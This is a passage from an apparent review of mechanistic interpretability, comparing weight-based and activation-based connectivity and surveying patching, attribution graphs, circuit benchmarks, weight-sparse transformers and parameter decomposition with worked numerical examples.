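They also analyzed 500 untrained networks, which already showed much of the agreement among downstream measures. This makes sense if both measures depend mainly on the same outgoing weights. The agreement among upstream measures developed during training. Training slightly reduced the gap between upstream and downstream clusters.

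This study shows that a functional graph built from correlations describes how units respond, but may give little information about how they affect the output. It did not compare weights with correlations directly, because its gradient measures use both the weights and the inputs. Its networks were small, and the task of recognizing digits may not have natural parts.

Only the fourth measure concerns interaction, in the sense that the effect of one unit depends on another. It is the counterpart, for small changes, of D(1,1) − D(1,0) − D(0,1) + D(0,0) in the first section, but it applies to the loss rather than to a later unit. With a squared-error loss, it can be nonzero even when two units simply add to the same output, because the loss grows faster than the error.

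Dropout made networks divide more clearly into clusters, both in this study and in that of Filan and colleagues. Lange and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They concluded that dropout makes groups of units behave almost like copies of each other, perhaps so that the network still works when some of them are switched off. Such a group has a high modularity score, but its units duplicate each other's work rather than dividing up a task.

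Copies could also affect lesion tests. Disabling a random group of units usually leaves some copies of each one working, while disabling a cluster of copies removes them all. Hod and colleagues doubt that this explains all their results. One reason is that activation clusters should be better than weight clusters at collecting copies, yet they were not reliably more important.

### Sparse wiring without separate functions

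In the comparisons so far, researchers looked for groups in networks trained without constraints on their wiring. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built the groups into the wiring and tested whether training would give them separate functions. Their networks had two modules of 25 neurons, with dense connections within each module and a fraction p of the possible connections in each direction between them.

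Each module received a picture of one digit. The network had to name one of the two digits, and which one depended on how many of them were odd. The task suits a division of labor because each module can identify its own digit and needs only one bit of information from the other module, which is whether the other digit is odd or even.

A standard measure of structural modularity, Q, compares the share of connections inside modules with the share expected by chance. For these networks it is

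Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

which cannot exceed 0.5. Béna and Goodman found only weak specialization even when Q was above 0.4, a level that would normally count as very modular. Specialization rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. Putting numbers into the formula helps to explain this:

| Connections in each direction (out of 625) | Q |
|---|---|
| 625 | 0 |
| 69 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.498 |

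At a Q of 0.4, each module still has about 69 connections to the other, though the task requires only one bit. Reducing the 69 connections to one greatly limits how much information the modules can exchange, but it barely changes Q.

Specialization also depended on factors not shown in the wiring diagram. It was weaker when the two digits tended to be the same, because a module could then learn about one digit from the other. It was stronger when the modules had few neurons. When each module saw both digits, the modules specialized mainly if each was too small to recognize both by itself.

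Specialization also changed from one time step to the next. With many connections, it fell as soon as the modules began to communicate. It continued to fall when the pictures were noisy, so that each step brought new information. The same weights can therefore support separate functions at one time step and shared ones at the next.

Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways: by training a separate network to read each digit from each module, by removing one module from the input of such a network, and by correlating the modules' states while holding one digit fixed. All three gave similar results, but they only measure which digit a module has information about. A module may hold information about the other digit without using it, so the modules' functions could be more separate than these measures suggest.

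*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, a 2026 paper, reports a similar result for networks trained with a penalty that encourages clusterable weights. The penalty lowered accuracy and did not give the modules meaningful roles. Making modules compete for inputs worked better, with little loss of accuracy. Filan and colleagues had found that encouraging clusterable weights lowered accuracy only slightly, but they used a very small network that classified images of digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels.

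### How much a low correlation can show

The coupling values for attention heads indicate that, in these three models, neither graph can substitute for the other. Ranking pairs of heads by output correlation would produce a very different list from ranking them by structural strength.

Two noisy measures of the same thing can agree poorly, so these results do not show that structure and function are unrelated. If both measures correlated at 0.3 with the true influence between heads, and their errors were unrelated, their correlation with each other would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, close to the 0.075 found in Llama. The same value could also arise if one measure were good and the other nearly useless, or if they measured two different things well.

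Merullo and colleagues found known connections much more easily from components of the heads' matrices than from whole matrices, which is an independent reason to doubt the structural measure. A structural graph made from components might therefore match activity better. The match might also improve if the functional graph kept the direction of each head's output and compared activity across tokens as well as within them.

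A high coupling would not be conclusive either. Heads in neighboring layers might have both stronger connections and more similar activity than heads far apart, which would produce a positive coupling even if the individual connections had no effect. Pythia's coupling of 0.40 in the early layers could partly reflect this. Comparing only pairs separated by the same number of layers would help rule it out.

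Low agreement between weights and activations also doesn't show which is more accurate. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) provides some evidence by comparing rows of weights in the feedforward layers of language and genomic models. Removing rows chosen for their unusual activations generally had a larger effect than removing other rows in the same layer, including rows with large weights. Ranking rows by weight size did not reproduce the order of these effects, and removing rows with similar weights could have very different effects. Activations were therefore the better guide to which rows mattered. But this result is about single rows, not the links between them, and a unit can be important without strongly influencing any particular other unit.

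To decide between the two graphs, researchers would have to change one head, measure the effect on another, and repeat this for enough pairs of heads to compare the effects with both graphs. None of the studies in this section did so.

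## What do interventions add?

Neither correlations nor weights show whether one unit changes another when the network runs. Researchers can test this by changing the first unit's activation, recomputing everything after it, and measuring the second unit's activation. The measured effect, called effective connectivity, depends on the value they give the first unit and on which other units they allow to respond.

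### Choosing the new value

The simplest intervention is to set a unit to zero, but zero may be a value the unit never takes. Suppose u is 10 on half of the inputs and 11 on the rest, and a later unit computes y = max(0, u − 9). On an input where u is 11, the effect depends on the replacement:

| Replacement for u | y |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Its value on another input (10) | 1 |
| Its average (10.5) | 1.5 |
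| Zero | 0 |

Setting u to zero removes both the part of u that varies and the constant part that y relies on. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set activations to zero in GPT-2 small, so they replaced them with averages instead. They took the averages over sentences with three different names, which preserved the grammar but removed the information that one name occurs twice in the original sentences. Averages over the original sentences would have kept that information, because a name repeats in all of them.

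Activation patching replaces a unit's value with the value it had in a run on another input. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, cite the argument that patching sets units only to values they actually take. But the combination of values across units can still be one that no input produces. In the four-unit network of the first section, B and C both copy A, so setting B to 0 while C stays at 1 creates such a combination.

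The second input also determines what the experiment tests. If it differs from the first by one random name, the experiment shows how the model prefers the right name to a random one. Mueller and colleagues point out that this is a different task from producing the right name.

Researchers can patch in two directions. They can start from the normal input and remove a unit's information, or start from the altered input and restore it. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, describe the first as a test of necessity and the second as a test of sufficiency. The two can give opposite results, as they do for B's effect on D and on the unit F introduced earlier:

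| Later unit | A is 1, B set to 0 | A is 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| D = max(0, B + C − 1) | Falls from 1 to 0 | Stays at 0 |
| F = min(1, B + C) | Stays at 1 | Rises from 0 to 1 |

### Direct and total effects

An intervention can also miss a connection because two routes cancel. Take

h = 2x

y = h − 2x

so that y is 0 whatever x is. If we raise x from 1 to 3, we can let the change reach h, y or both:

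| What receives the new x | h | y |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 6 | 0 |
| Only y | 2 | −4 |
| Only h | 6 | 4 |

The direct effect of x on y is −4 and the effect through h is 4, so the total effect is zero. A researcher who patched x in the ordinary way would see neither effect. Correlations with y would not reveal them either, because y never varies.

Predicting how y will change when x changes requires the total effect, while finding which units connect directly requires the direct effect. In a linear network, the weights determine both. If h passed through a nonlinearity, the sizes of the effects would depend on the input.

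### Testing one edge

To measure direct effects, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes a unit's output along some routes and not others. Take the sentence "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed a cup to", and the edge from head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) to the name mover heads, which copy "Anna" to the output. Head 8.6 may affect the name movers' queries, which help determine where they attend. The procedure has five steps:

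1. Run the model on this sentence and on one with three unrelated names, such as "When Grace and Paul arrived, Emma handed a cup to". Save every head's output in both runs.
2. Run the first sentence again. Give head 8.6 its output from the second sentence, and hold all the other heads at their outputs from the first. Let the MLP layers and normalization recompute.
3. Save the queries that the name movers would compute in this run.
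4. Run the first sentence once more, replacing only the name movers' queries with the saved ones. Everything after them responds as usual.
5. Measure how much the logit difference (the score for "Anna" minus the score for "Tom") has fallen.

Holding the other heads fixed in the second step blocks every route through them. Routes through MLP layers remain open, so the effect is direct only in a graph of attention heads. The last step measures how much the edge matters to the answer, not how much it changes the queries, so a large change in the queries would score zero if the answer did not depend on it. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

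### Finding the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backward from the output. The model's average logit difference was 3.56, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. They first patched the direct path from each head to the output. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads attended to the right name with an average weight of 0.59, and their matrices copied names in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They called these heads name movers. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, because these heads lower the logits of the names they attend to.

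Next they searched for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found four, the S-inhibition heads, which include 8.6. When they patched all four together, the name movers attended more to the first "Tom" and less to "Anna". They then found that the duplicate token and induction heads affect the S-inhibition heads' values, and that the previous token heads affect the induction heads' keys.

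Patching also showed what the S-inhibition heads transmit. The team copied these heads' outputs from sentences in which the names had changed, or the order of the first two names, or both. The resulting logit difference was approximately

2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 if the heads signal the correct position of the repeated name and −1 if they signal the other name's position. The variable t is 1 if they signal the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. Position therefore mattered more than identity. With both signals reversed, the model preferred the wrong name by 3.16.

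To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues kept its 26 heads and replaced the other heads' outputs with their averages. The circuit retained 87 per cent of the logit difference. They then removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. The two still behaved alike when the team removed random heads or all the heads with one role. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the original logit difference, so although the circuit can do the task, it doesn't include all the ways the model can do it.

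The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model rules out whichever name is repeated, repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that did this, the error rate rose from 0.7 to 23 per cent. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

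### Backups and copies

When the team removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over, including eight that the team called backup name movers. They suspect that dropout during training made the model robust to missing parts. Similarly, removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of these layers together stopped the model from doing the task. The team had left the MLP layers out of the circuit.

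A backup can be as simple as this: P copies A, G computes max(0, A − P), and the output is P + G. When A is 1:

| | P | G | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P removed, G held at its normal value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P alone produces the output in the normal run, but removing it changes nothing unless we stop G from responding. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prevent this kind of response in GPT-2 small by "pinning" later heads to their normal values. Without pinning, patching the backup name movers had a larger effect (0.74) than patching the primary ones (0.14). With pinning, patching the primary heads had the larger effect (1.16, versus 0.60 for the backups).

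Pinning does not help with F = min(1, B + C), because both copies are already active in the normal run. The measured effect of zero is correct for changing B alone, but it does not show that B is unconnected to F.

Testing every combination is impossible in practice, as even 26 heads have 67 million subsets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues built JuntaLearner, which learns which sets of heads to patch. It begins with large sets, which can contain a head together with its backups, and gradually shrinks them. This worked better than training on single heads in all three models they studied. Pinning helped less consistently. Pinning all eligible heads worsened the results in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, and in Qwen3-1.7B it improved one of three measures and worsened the other two.

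### Gradient estimates

Exact patching requires a separate run for every unit and every input. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates each effect from a slope:

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × slope of the output with respect to that activation

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all units. To score an edge, researchers multiply the change in the earlier unit's output by the slope at the later unit's input. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes this method, edge attribution patching, as a first-order approximation to patching the edge.

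The slope at a single point gives a poor estimate of an effect when the relationship bends. Suppose y = min(1, x) and we change x from 2 to 0. The true effect on y is −1, but the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients averages the slopes at several points between the two values. Five evenly spaced points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2) have an average slope of 0.4, so the estimate is −0.8. More points would bring it closer to −1. Other methods change the rules for calculating slopes inside the transformer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that one of these, RelP, works well for edges between large modules as well as for finer units.

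An estimate can be more informative than the exact effect it approximates. One version of integrated gradients gradually moves the whole input from one example to the other, so B and C fall from 1 to 0 together. F starts to fall only when they reach 0.5, so its average slope with respect to each is 0.5. The method therefore gives B and C an effect of −0.5 each, while exact patching of one unit at a time gives both an effect of zero.

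Another method, ACDC, searches for a circuit by deleting edges. According to *CircuitKIT*, it permanently removes an edge if performance stays close enough to that of the full model. Applied to F, it would delete whichever of the edges from B and C it tried first and keep the other.

### Attribution graphs

Researchers can also calculate effects between features for a single prompt. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues start from a language model whose MLP layers they have replaced with a cross-layer transcoder. They add the transcoder's errors back as constants, so that the activations and outputs match the original model exactly on that prompt. They also freeze the attention patterns and the divisors used in normalization. Every direct effect on a feature's input is then linear, and

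edge = activation of the source feature × virtual weight

The edge is zero if the source is inactive or the virtual weight is zero, so it depends on both activity and wiring, as do the dataset averages in an earlier section. Here the virtual weight also includes routes through attention heads, multiplied by how strongly each head attends on this prompt.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, again has separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by setting features to the negative of their usual activation. When they did this to the features that detect a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. As expected from the graph, the last digit changed but the approximate size did not. The researchers warn against reading much into which wrong digit the model gave.

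To compare graphs with interventions more generally, they calculated each feature's influence on every later feature. They took the absolute values of the edges, scaled them so that each feature's inputs summed to 1, and added up the strengths of all routes from one feature to the other. They then ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The Spearman (rank) correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72.

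The agreement is good, but part of it is built in. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention frozen during the ablations too, so removing a source has to change its target's input by roughly the edge's value. They say that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed" and that the real test is whether effects spread beyond the direct targets as predicted.

A stricter test was to make the same change in the original model and the replacement, then compare the effects in later layers. After one layer, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The normalized error was considerable, at about 0.4, and errors compounded over further layers. In the more detailed results, similarity after one layer ranged from roughly 60 to 80 per cent. A path across many layers is therefore much less certain than a single edge.

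Two models can have the same activations but different connections. Suppose that in the original model, unit Q copies unit P and unit R copies Q, while in the replacement model both Q and R copy P. All three units have the same activation on every input in both models, but setting Q to zero turns R off only in the original. A cross-layer transcoder's connections can differ from the original model's in this way because one feature can write to many layers. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven steps through Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in layer 1. If the original model strengthens the concept layer by layer, the simpler graph does not show this.

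Attribution graphs also show only active features, so they omit features whose suppression matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, and finding them required comparing prompts with known and unknown names. The transcoder's errors also leave gaps in the graphs. When a prompt asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so researchers could not trace the model's refusal to its source.

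### Why a head attends where it does

Freezing attention leaves out an important part of the computation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why an attention head attended to that token.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that an attention score multiplies the current token's vector by an earlier token's vector, with a fixed matrix between them. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

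term = current token's feature × earlier token's feature × fixed weight for the pair

A term is zero unless both features are active, so the two features interact in the joint sense defined in the first section. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph to find out which scores need explaining.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Suppressing the aunt-and-uncle features on "Sally", for these heads only, made the model predict other typical names for an aunt. This required changes to 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. When attention was frozen in the remaining heads, fewer than half as many changes were enough, so they had probably been compensating.

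The team also used the method to study how a model answers whether bananas are yellow. Some heads attended to "banana" when the stated color was correct, and others when it was not. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. The team had assumed that the model would work out the color of bananas and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

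Kamath and colleagues explain each token's score separately, although tokens compete for attention. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that accounts for this competition. It splits the matrix that produces a head's scores into pairs of directions and treats each earlier component's output along each direction as a possible signal. It then removes the most important signals until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. The method requires one run of the model, with no transcoder or second input.

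Analysing attention itself, rather than raw scores, removes many irrelevant connections. Scores of 5 and 0 produce the same attention as 8 and 3, so a signal that adds 3 to both does not change attention. For the indirect-object task, the average graph shrank from 639 edges with an earlier version of the method to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2-2B. An automatic test found interpretable descriptions for 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 small, but only 31 per cent in Gemma. These removals are calculations about one head's attention, but Franco and colleagues also removed some signals from the running model, which often changed its performance on the task.

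The traced circuits differed from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small they depended on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M on smaller changes in wording. Most patching methods, as usually applied, cannot show these differences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that developers designed and tested these methods mainly for circuits of a whole task, averaging scores over many inputs. A positive effect on one prompt can then cancel a negative effect on another.

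### How well do these methods recover connections?

The most direct test of a method uses a network whose circuit is known. For part of their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to do the indirect-object task with a circuit they had specified. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked an edge in the circuit above an edge outside it.

| Method | Score |
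|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching, slopes averaged over activations | 0.81 |
| Edge attribution patching, averages as new values | 0.78 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching, values from a second input | 0.73 |
| Edge attribution patching, slopes averaged over inputs | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 |

Exact patching performed worst, although it measures effects that several of the other methods only estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, or that effects measured one edge at a time do not predict what happens when many edges change together. Too few examples would normally push a score toward 0.5, not below it, so the second explanation seems more likely.

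Information flow routes, which compares activations without changing anything, did as well as one of the gradient methods. The test uses a single small model with an artificial circuit, so modest differences in score may not carry over to other models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists no scores on this test for the methods that teams submitted later that year.

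Nobody knows the true edges of an ordinary language model, so the rest of the benchmark tests behavior. It keeps only a method's highest-ranked edges or units (the circuit), replaces everything else with values from a second input, and measures faithfulness. Faithfulness is 0 if the circuit does no better than a model with everything replaced, and 1 if it matches the full model. CPR is the average faithfulness over many circuit sizes, and CMD is the average distance of faithfulness from 1, so a lower CMD is better.

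CPR and CMD disagree when a circuit overshoots the full model. Leaving out the heads that lower the right name's score can make a circuit favor that name more strongly than the full model does. A circuit with a faithfulness of 2 at every size has a CPR of 2 and a CMD of 1, while a circuit that matches the full model perfectly has a CPR of only 1 and a CMD of 0.

On the indirect-object task, edge attribution patching with slopes averaged over activations had a CMD of 0.01 to 0.03 in four models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. Information flow routes scored between 0.42 and 0.83 on the same task, so intervention-based estimates reproduced behavior much better. On difficult science questions, the same patching method had a CMD of 0.37 in Llama-3.1-8B. Arad and colleagues report further gains from averaging several methods and from discarding edges whose estimated effect changed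 sign between data samples.

In September 2026, the Matryoshka Attribution method of Arora and colleagues led the benchmark's public ranking with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large circuits. A month later, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the released circuits, using heads and whole layers as units. The circuits' average CMD was 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner. Most of Matryoshka Attribution's advantage in CPR came from overshooting, although its circuits also recovered the behavior at smaller sizes.

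Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured how much removing the circuit lowers a model's performance on its task, and whether it harms performance on other tasks. The table gives averages over five tasks in three models, with more weight on small circuits and no credit for overshooting.

| Method for ranking heads | Performance the circuit keeps | Performance lost without it | Loss minus damage to other tasks |
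|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner has an advantage in the second column of scores because it trains on the loss reported there. Exact patching of single heads still did almost as well, so backups do not usually ruin a ranking of heads. The main drawback of exact patching was that it was slow. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, it took 97 minutes, while JuntaLearner took about 15.

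These behavioral scores apply to whole sets of units and can't confirm individual edges. For example, if F = min(1, B + C), a circuit containing B but not C reproduces the output perfectly, so the missing connection from C would not lower its score.

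## Can a network be built or rewritten so that its weights show its interactions?

The weights of an ordinary network are hard to read because nearly all of them are nonzero and many have little effect on how it processes its data. Pruning virtual weights after training helps, but removing 70 per cent of them from a tiny language model still left about 99 million. Researchers have therefore tried to train networks with few weights, to split a trained network's weights into parts that it rarely needs at the same time, and to learn features with few connections.

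### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited the activations, so that only about a quarter were nonzero at most points in the model.

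The zero weights give individual dimensions of the residual stream a meaning that they lack in ordinary transformers, where rotating the stream and adjusting the weights to match doesn't change the output. In a sparse model, such a rotation would fill the weight matrices with nonzero values. Because each neuron can read and write only a few dimensions, training favors storing a concept in one dimension over spreading it across many.

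To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A unit can be a neuron, a single dimension of a head's queries, keys or values, or a single dimension that a layer reads from or writes to the stream. Each unit has an on-off switch with the same setting for all inputs and tokens. Switching a unit off fixes it at its average activation. They trained the switches to keep as few units on as possible while aiming for a task loss of 0.15 (a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer). The circuit's edges are the nonzero weights between the remaining units.

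Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss. Removing a circuit's few units from the full model severely harmed the model's performance on the task.

However, sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights improved its ability and shrank its circuits, but the team has not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the leading models.

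They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with simple maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. This suggests the dense model has a similar signal, but it doesn't show that the same connections produce it.

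### Closing strings and counting brackets

The circuit for closing a string has 12 units and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the string. The head's query is nearly constant.

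The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could work out a circuit this small from the weights, without any data from the task.

A second circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head tests whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, which correctly indicates a nested list. Among forty tokens they give 0.05, so the model should wrongly close the nested list with one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that the full model does make this mistake on long lists. It also closes a flat list with two brackets if an earlier comment contains an unmatched open bracket, as expected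 from the circuit.

This circuit's weights would be much harder to interpret without data. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some units that the team left out of its description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think tracing the circuit would probably require examples of the task. Sparse training reduces the number of possible connections, but researchers still need activations to find which ones a task uses.

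### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, and their circuits looked interpretable. But several tests suggested that these circuits did not show how the full model worked.

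In one test, the circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence about a male name and "when" after one about a female name, a nonsense task that the model had no reason to learn. The pruning method still found a circuit of about 30 units that did it with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Choosing "he" or "she" correctly took about 10 units.

In the circuit for "he" and "she", pruning replaced one mechanism with another. The full model's attention head attends back to the name. The pruned version has no query or key units, so its head attends to every token equally, but the circuit still works because the remaining value units respond almost only to names. In other circuits, some units changed roles. One responded positively to male names in the full model and negatively to female names in the pruned circuit.

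The pruned circuits also behaved differently from the full model on new inputs. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the gender of the first name. If the two names always differ in gender, a circuit can also get the pronoun right by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. Drori pruned one model 100 times on sentences of this kind, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right 81 per cent of the time.

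Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. The tests also set removed units to zero rather than to their averages, as Gao and colleagues had done, because zeros gave smaller circuits. Drori acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for "he" and "she" would then have had about 100 units. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, since it correctly predicted mistakes that the full model makes. But a small circuit with a low loss is poor evidence of how the full model works unless it passes a test of this kind.

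A comment on Drori's post explains how pruning can produce almost any result. Suppose two units add 3 and −3 to the score for "when" after a female name. They cancel, so the model does not predict "when", but if we remove only the second unit, the circuit predicts it strongly. The comment proposes a stricter test that restores the combination of removed units that lowers the circuit's performance the most. In this example, restoring the second unit would return the score to zero and show that the circuit is false.

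### Can single weights be explained?

Even a faithful circuit describes only one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights have a simple role across all kinds of text. They removed a weight, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, such as when the current word is "import" or "from".

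They then restored the weight only where the rule held. For a good rule, this had to recover at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25 per cent. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the tokens, and its average score had to hold up reliably on ten new samples of text. The table shows how many of the sampled nonzero MLP weights had such a rule.

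| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helped, but most nonzero weights still had no reliable rule. More of these weights may have a simple role than this result suggests, because the rules mainly referred to nearby tokens and could not easily express meaning. But even a reliable rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The rules also came from removing weights and running the model on text, so they are not evidence that anyone could read the roles from the weights alone.

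### Splitting weights into components

Parameter decomposition starts with an ordinary trained model and leaves its weights unchanged. It rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term is a subcomponent, which measures how far the input points along one direction, v, and writes that amount along another direction, u. The remainder, Δ, should be close to zero.

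Suppose a layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, so all four of its weights are nonzero. The layer can be split into two subcomponents, one that reads the sum and writes it to y₁, and one that reads the difference and writes it to y₂. If x₁ and x₂ are both 3, removing the second subcomponent changes nothing because the difference is zero, but removing only one of its two weights would change y₂ from 0 to 3 or −3. A subcomponent can therefore be unnecessary on an input even when each of its weights appears to matter.

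Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed a version of this method at the company Goodfire. At each training step, it does the following:

1. A second network gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token.
2. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a number m between g and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 must stay, while one with an importance of 0 can stay, go or shrink by any amount.
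3. It chooses these numbers at random in some runs. In others, it searches for the allowed values that change the model's predictions most.
4. It adjusts the subcomponents and the second network to keep the predictions close to the original ones, with as few important subcomponents as possible. A further penalty discourages subcomponents that are important on many tokens.

The search in the third step is the stricter test described above. If two subcomponents add 3 and −3, removing both changes nothing, so a simpler method might rate both as unimportant. The search can also remove just one of them, which changes the output, so both must count as important. The search also discourages splitting one mechanism into many narrow copies, because it could switch on all the copies rated unimportant at once and make the output wrong.

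### Results in a language model

Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, but the decomposition used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of these (about 2 per cent) were important at a given token. Making up to four times as many subcomponents available in training did not increase the number used.

The next table shows how well the model predicts new text when it runs on subcomponents without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its original training computation the model had used when it reached the same loss.

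| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

A loss of 2.94 keeps nearly all of the improvement from training, since guessing every token with equal probability would give a loss of about 10.8. But the last 88 per cent of the training computation went into lowering the loss from 2.94 to 2.71. The decomposition fails under a determined search for harmful removals. The KL divergence from the original predictions, which is zero when predictions are identical, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Braun and colleagues do not think a decomposition should withstand every search, since a search can also exploit interference between parts that the model isn't using, but they do not know how much resistance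 is enough.

One example shows how much the choice of test matters. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues looked twice for the subcomponents behind this prediction, once with the search for harmful removals and once without it.

| Subcomponents kept | "her" with the rest removed | "her" under the worst removals found |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
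| 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents are easy to understand. Four carry the fact that a princess is female forward to the next token, and two respond to the verb "lost". They are enough to produce "her" when everything else is turned off, but they cannot outweigh the parts of the model that favor other words. The graph with 150 subcomponents is much harder to understand but, on this evidence, much closer to what the model does.

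### What the components' weights show

Splitting the query and key matrices also splits each attention score into a sum over pairs of subcomponents, like the pairs of features in the previous section. Here each pair has a fixed weight for each distance between the tokens. Braun and colleagues compared these weights across pairs, using only the usual sign of each subcomponent's activity from the data.

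For one pair of subcomponents, the weights in several heads were largest at short distances, suggesting that the pair makes these heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, as expected from the weights. Both subcomponents are important on more than 96 per cent of tokens, so the data add little to what the weights show.

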